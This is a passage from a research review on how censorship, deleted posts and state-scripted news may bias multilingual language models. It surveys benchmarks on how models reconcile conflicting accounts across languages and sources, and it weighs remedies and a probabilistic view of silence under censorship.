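The researchers would add unrelated text to the shorter versions so that every model trained on the same amount of text. They would train several models on each version and score the models' answers for tone, the names of the dead, and phrases from the scripted articles.

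If the share of critical documents alone determines tone, the models trained with deletion and those trained with addition should be equally favourable to the government. They should still differ on the names and the scripted phrases, because only the models trained with addition could learn the names or memorise the phrases. The models trained with both would show whether deletion and addition make each other more effective. Repeating the experiment with complete accounts of the events in a second language would show how much of the deleted information a model can recover from that language.

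The deletion version would also represent self-censorship, because a document that nobody dared to write is missing from the training text, just like one that a censor removed.

A cheaper test would be to continue pretraining one copy of an open model on archived posts that Chinese censors had deleted, and another copy on surviving posts with the same subjects, dates and lengths. If the deleted posts narrowed the gap between Chinese and English more than the surviving ones did, deletion would probably account for part of the gap. If they did not, deletion could still contribute, because the archives contain only the posts that someone saved.

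## What models do with conflicting accounts

Deletion and state-written text can make accounts in one language contradict those in another. A model may encounter these contradictions in its training text or in documents supplied with a question, such as web search results. Reconciliation is how the model handles the conflict.

Suppose a Chinese article says that 12 people died in a factory fire and an English article says 40. A tester gives a model both articles and asks for the death toll in each language. There are four main outcomes:

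| Outcome | Question in Chinese | Question in English |
|---|---|---|
| Reports both accounts | 12 or 40, with the source of each | 12 or 40, with the source of each |
| Weighs the accounts and defends one | 40, with reasons | 40, with the same reasons |
| Always favours one language | 40 | 40 |
| Follows the language of the question | 12 | 40 |

The last outcome is query-language preference, which a tester can detect by asking the question in both languages. A model that answers 40, the English article's figure, both times may have weighed the evidence or may favour English. The tester can check which by translating each article into the other's language. A model that weighed the evidence should still answer 40, while one that always favours English will switch to 12.

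### Facts that are missing and facts that conflict

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced WALDO, a set of about 12,000 questions based on Wikipedia. Each question is about a fact that editors added to a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali article but that was missing from the English article on the same subject. The researchers gave eight models both articles and asked each question in English and in the other article's language.

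The researchers also created conflicts by having a language model insert a false version of each fact into the English article. For example, the Chinese article on the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy says he became Manchester United's interim manager in October 2024, and the altered English article says September.

To keep the models from answering from memory, the researchers used only facts dated after a model's training data ended, and dropped any question it could answer without the articles. They then calculated

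agreement gap = % of answers that match the non-English article when the question is in that article's language − % that match it when the question is in English.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had these results for the Chinese articles:

| The English article | Question in Chinese | Question in English | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the fact | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 points |
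| Contradicts the fact | 87.5% | 23.9% | 63.6 points |

When only the Chinese article had the fact, GPT-5.5 found it whichever language the researchers asked in. When the articles disagreed, it usually followed the one in the language of the question. The other models showed a similar pattern. When one article lacked the fact, the gap between question languages was small in the five commercial models and between 12 and 18 points in three small open ones. When the articles disagreed, the gap averaged 55.7 points across all eight models.

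The inserted facts were always false and always in English, so the researchers repeated the test with the true fact in English and the false one in the other language. The models still followed the language of the question. The order and length of the articles did not explain the results, and the gap remained large when the researchers added four pages from a web search.

These results suggest that replacing an account may affect search-based answers more than deleting it. If Chinese pages omit the cause of a riot, a model can take the cause from an English page. If they give an official cause, the model will probably repeat it to someone who asks in Chinese. But Ki and colleagues tested only facts missing from English, and they created conflicts by changing details such as dates, names and numbers. Models may treat politically sensitive conflicts differently, especially if their training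 data covered the event.

WALDO also told the models to answer in one sentence and cite the most relevant article, so its results show which account a model chooses when it has little room to report both.

### Contradictory statements in news articles

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) tests how 12 models handle contradictory statements hidden in collections of real news articles. A sentence in one article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of Cinderfax, an invented band, while a sentence in another names John Ashwren. The researchers used Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish, and asked each model for the singer's name.

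GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 cases when the text was about 1,000 words long, and in 13 of 2,400 when it was about 25,000 words long. The other models did little better, and the best result in the short texts was 23 of 2,400.

The question ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name, which discouraged models from mentioning a conflict. Without this instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 short cases, or 37%. The smaller GPT-5-nano did so in 12% of short cases but 0.4% of long ones. The researchers had also set the models to reason as little as possible. They cite other work in which leading models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when told to look for them. Models therefore fail to mention conflicts partly because of how the user asks.

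To measure language preferences, Östling and Kurfalı made two versions of each text, swapping the languages of the two conflicting statements. A model that chose the English statement in both versions was choosing by language, while one that chose the same name both times was choosing on some other basis.

Across the 12 models, statements in every other language were favoured over those in Russian, at every length of text. In the longest texts, models tended to favour Chinese. Models from China and from Western countries had broadly similar preferences. Many models also favoured the language of the question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose a statement in each language over one in another language in the longest texts, counting only cases where its choice followed the language.

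| Language of the statement | Question in Chinese | Question in English | Question in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 97% | 89% |
| Chinese | 69% | 33% | 20% |
| Russian | 9% | 20% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 favoured English whatever the language of the question, but Chinese and Russian statements did much better when the question was in the same language. A model can therefore have both a fixed preference for one language and a preference for the language of the question.

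The researchers' claim that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases appears to be mistaken. GPT-5-mini's choices between English and Russian followed the language in 97 cases, which the researchers compare with a maximum of 1,200, the total for all ten language pairs. The maximum for one pair is 120, so the choice followed the language 81% of the time. Across all pairs, GPT-5.2's choices followed the language in 649 of 1,200 cases, or 54%. Random choices would produce about 50%, so the direction of the choices is better evidence. English won 273 of the 302 cases that involved it.

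Nobody knows why Russian did so badly. The models could find answers in texts entirely in Russian, so poor reading ability doesn't fully explain it. If the preference also applies to real news, a model summarising the war in Ukraine might drop a claim by Russian state media, but it might equally drop a report by an independent Russian journalist.

The strong preference for English differs from the WALDO results, in which GPT-5.5 usually followed the Chinese article when asked in Chinese. The two studies used different models and different tests. WALDO supplied two full articles on the subject of the question, while Östling and Kurfalı placed single sentences with English-sounding names in articles machine-translated from English. It is unclear which difference matters most.

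### A model's memory against a document

A document may contradict the answer a model would give from memory. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, tested this conflict on six models in ten languages. They first asked each question without a document to get the model's answer from memory, then supplied a document in the same language that supported a different answer.

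When a model's answer from memory was correct but the document was false, it kept that answer on only 13.4% of questions about people, places and other entities, and on 28.4% of yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. When the answer from memory was wrong and the document was right, the model corrected it in more than 80% of cases on both sets of questions.

This experiment overstates how easily a document changes a model's answer in ordinary use, because the instructions told the models to answer from the document and give no explanation. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning and translated the questions from English. But many search-based chatbots receive similar instructions to rely on the pages they find. A model that learned an accurate account of a protest in training could still repeat a false one from a search result.

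Zhao and colleagues also gave the models a true document in one language and a false one in another. The table shows how often two of the models correctly answered questions about entities, counting only questions they had answered correctly from memory in both languages.

| Model | Question in the true document's language | Question in the false document's language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.0% | 29.1% |
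| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5% | 37.6% |

The language of the question therefore mattered even when the model had learned the answer. Both models are old, but the effect resembles the one WALDO found in much newer models.

The documents' language also mattered, but its effect depended on the type of question. On reasoning questions, documents in languages with a lot of training text, such as Chinese and Japanese, were generally the most persuasive. On questions about entities, documents in Icelandic or Swahili could correct a model's mistakes better than Chinese ones. The researchers suggest that a shared alphabet helps, because many of the names were originally written in Latin letters, which Icelandic and Swahili also use. Chinese documents might therefore be more persuasive about Chinese officials, whose names are originally written in Chinese characters, but the study did not test this.

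### Repetition against credibility

Governments can publish the same text many times, as Chinese newspapers do with scripted news. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether repetition matters more to a model than the source of a claim. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured

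source preference = probability of an answer with the sources named − probability of the same answer without them.

If naming a government office as the source of one table raises the probability of that table's answer from 50% to 62%, the preference for the government source is 12 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government sources, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models switched from the government's answer to the user's. Repetition shifted the preference by an average of 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence.

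Two users with identical tables shifted the models' answers by 34 points. The shift was only 6 points, and the models kept to the government's answer, when the researchers named both users above a single table. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models much more than the number of people who supported the claim.

In this experiment, repetition made models more likely to believe the less credible source over the government. With state-written news, repetition and a preference for official sources could both favour the government. Suppose 30 newspapers print the same official account of a riot, and one exile publishes a different account. These 31 documents contain only two independent accounts, but a model influenced by the number of copies will treat the official one as much better supported than it is.

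The evidence for this is indirect. Schuster and colleagues used short tables in English, with sources modelled on American ones, so the results may differ for Chinese newspapers. They also usually required the models to choose an answer. When they added the option "Can't be answered", most models chose it in fewer than half of cases, even though nothing in the tables showed which answer was right.

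### Conflicts between Wikipedia editions

Researchers can find many real conflicts in Wikipedia instead of inventing them. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in the same edition. A contradiction between language editions is therefore not necessarily a result of national politics or censorship.

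Different groups of volunteers write and update each language edition of Wikipedia. In *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) matched tables on the same subjects across editions and classified the inconsistencies between them. Such tables could provide examples of everyday factual conflicts to compare with political ones.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) studies three events from Romanian history that other countries remember differently: a battle against Hungary in 1330, a night attack on the Ottoman army in 1462, and the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940. It compares articles in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian, Turkish and English and tracks how they changed between 2005 and 2024. It also tests whether language models can act as neutral judges. With ordinary prompts, the models tended to choose a side.

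The study does not treat the midpoint between two accounts as neutral. If one article says that an army lost 1,000 soldiers and another says 9,000, neither supports a figure of 5,000. A model that reports both figures and their sources is more accurate than one that averages them.

*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) compares coverage of the war in Ukraine and finds that Russian and Ukrainian outlets often blame opposite sides for attacks without mentioning the other account. For example, the Russian state agency TASS blamed Ukrainian forces for attacks in the Sumy region, while the *Kyiv Independent* blamed Russian forces. A model that detects only explicit denials would miss this contradiction.

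### Looking for tests with censored accounts

A direct test would give a model a censored and an uncensored account of the same event and record which of the four outcomes follows. No such test seems to exist yet, though several studies are similar or could supply the material for one.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gives models opposing national accounts of historical events and tests how they evaluate them. However, a national viewpoint can be sincere and need not result from censorship.

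In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one. Under neutral prompts, models mostly agreed with the factual account. When prompts explicitly asked for revisionist content, all the models moved sharply towards the revisionist account. The researchers used the two accounts to score the models' responses, so the test measures what a model says about an event and how easily a user can change it, but not how a model reconciles two documents.

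Ruwiki, a Russian online encyclopedia, may offer the best material. Its creators copied Russian Wikipedia and changed the content to conform to Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1.9 million articles from the two sites and classifies the main subjects of the changes. Both versions of an article are in Russian, so a tester could first present them to a model without naming the sites and see which account it favours. The tester could then translate each version into English in turn to measure the effect of language.

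Another source is Li and colleagues' collection of state media. They extracted 432,329 statements about Crimea from Russian-language articles by Russian outlets and 428,557 from Ukrainian-language articles by Ukrainian outlets. Each statement makes sense on its own, so a tester could pair those that disagree. But both sets come from state media, so neither can represent an uncensored account.

### Remedies and their costs

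Researchers have tried to change how models handle conflicting accounts by giving them instructions, altering their internal calculations, and training them further. The table gives the main results.

| Remedy | Model | Gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction to give only a name | GPT-5.2 | Gave both names in 37% of short cases, up from almost none | Still gave one name in the other 63% |
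| Tell the model to assess sources and ignore repetition | Open models of several sizes | Reduced the effect of repetition | Usually too weak to restore the original order of sources |
| Switch off eight attention heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement gap fell from 63.0 to 55.9 points | Small gain, and requires access to the model's weights |
| Train on conflicts between articles | Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement gap fell from 63.0 to 1.5 points | Requires the correct answers in advance |
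| Train against repetition | Gemma 3 4B | Effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points | Preference for a government source over no source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points |

Attention heads are small parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Ki and colleagues looked for heads whose output pushed the model towards the article in the language of the question, then switched them off. This reduced the model's preference for that article more than switching off the same number of random heads did, which suggests that they had found some of the relevant parts. But most of the preference remained, so many other parts probably contribute.

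Training worked much better. The researchers rewarded the model for giving the original fact, regardless of the question's language, and penalised it for giving the inserted one. In the training examples, the non-English article always contained the correct answer. The model could therefore have closed the gap by learning to always answer from that article, which would replace its preference for the query language with a fixed preference for the non-English article.

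The researchers also nearly closed the gap when they reversed the roles of the articles. If they retrained the models for that run, the models could have learned to rely on the English article instead; otherwise, the models may have learned to recognise some sign of the invented facts. Neither skill would help with a real censored account, where nobody can supply the correct answer for every conflict and the false version may not look artificial.

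Schuster and colleagues trained a model to ignore repetition, using an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher saw each table once, while the model in training saw one table repeated and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. This method needs no correct answers, because it teaches only that a second copy should not change the result. Its main weakness is that it preserves the teacher's other preferences, including the one for government sources. The experiment also used exact copies, whereas newspapers may shorten or reword an official script.

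Another approach is to translate all the documents into one language before the model reads them. This removes the most obvious clue to which document matches the question, but translation may change the tone of an account or lose the wording that identifies it as state-written.

Making a model compare the arguments in its sources can also help, as *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* found with disputed territories. But the paper scores answers only on whether they name the controlling country, so explaining the dispute earns no credit.

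### When one account survives because the other was deleted

Reporting both accounts seems fair when both are available, but after successful censorship a model may find only one. For example, if Weibo's censors followed their orders after the 2011 clash in Guangzhou, a model that summarised the surviving posts would report police bravery but not the accusations that the government fired first.

Whether the absence of a contrary account supports the official one depends on whether people could have published it. This can be expressed as a ratio:

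weight of silence = chance of finding no contrary account if the official account is true / chance of finding none if it is false.

Suppose witnesses would publish a contrary account 90% of the time if the official one were false, and 10% of the time if it were true. Without censorship, the weight of silence is 90/10, or 9, so finding no contrary account is good evidence for the official one. Now suppose censors delete 95% of contrary accounts. A contrary account then survives 4.5% of the time if the official account is false and 0.5% of the time if it is true. The weight of silence falls to 99.5/95.5, or about 1.04, so silence is almost no evidence for the official account.

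A model would also be wrong to treat every gap in the record as proof that the official account is false. But a contrary account that survives deserves as much weight as it would without censorship, provided that censors delete true and false claims at the same rate. In this example, a contrary account is nine times as likely to appear if the official account is false, with or without the deletions. If censors delete true claims at a higher rate, the surviving accounts are less reliable.

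The argument for presenting conflicting accounts equally is that a model often cannot identify the correct one, and its developer should not settle political disputes for millions of users. Equal presentation lets readers see that a disagreement exists and judge it for themselves. This works well for sincere disputes, such as the one over the Liancourt Rocks. But it rewards a government for inventing an account, because even a baseless claim gets half the answer. It also doesn't help when censors have deleted all but one account.

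Weighing sources by their independence deals with both problems. The model would count 30 copies of an official script as one source and check whether each source could have published something different. It would give a government's account of its own police less weight than agreement between witnesses who had no contact with each other. The same rule would apply in every country. Thirty Western newspapers that reprint one agency report are also one source, and an exile group may have reasons to exaggerate.

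It is hard to establish that sources are independent. State-written text often appears on ordinary websites, and a false claim can spread among people who are free to disagree with it. Someone also has to decide which governments to distrust and on which subjects. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but acknowledge that special interests can capture them and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible. A government can also be the best source on its own decisions. If China's central bank announces an interest rate cut, the lack of independent confirmation is little reason to doubt the new rate.

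Weighing accounts by their independence is therefore the better rule for events that a government has a motive to hide, provided that the answer explains the weighing. If a user asks who fired first in Guangzhou, a model could answer that the surviving posts favour the police but cannot settle the question, because leaked instructions ordered censors to remove claims that the government had fired first. The model should not invent the missing testimony or assign it a probability without evidence.

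Such an answer is possible only because a former employee leaked the instructions. Most deleted posts have no such record. Even when it is unknown whether anyone tried to publish a different account, the model's answer can still state that its sources all come from government-controlled media and that people there could not safely have published one.
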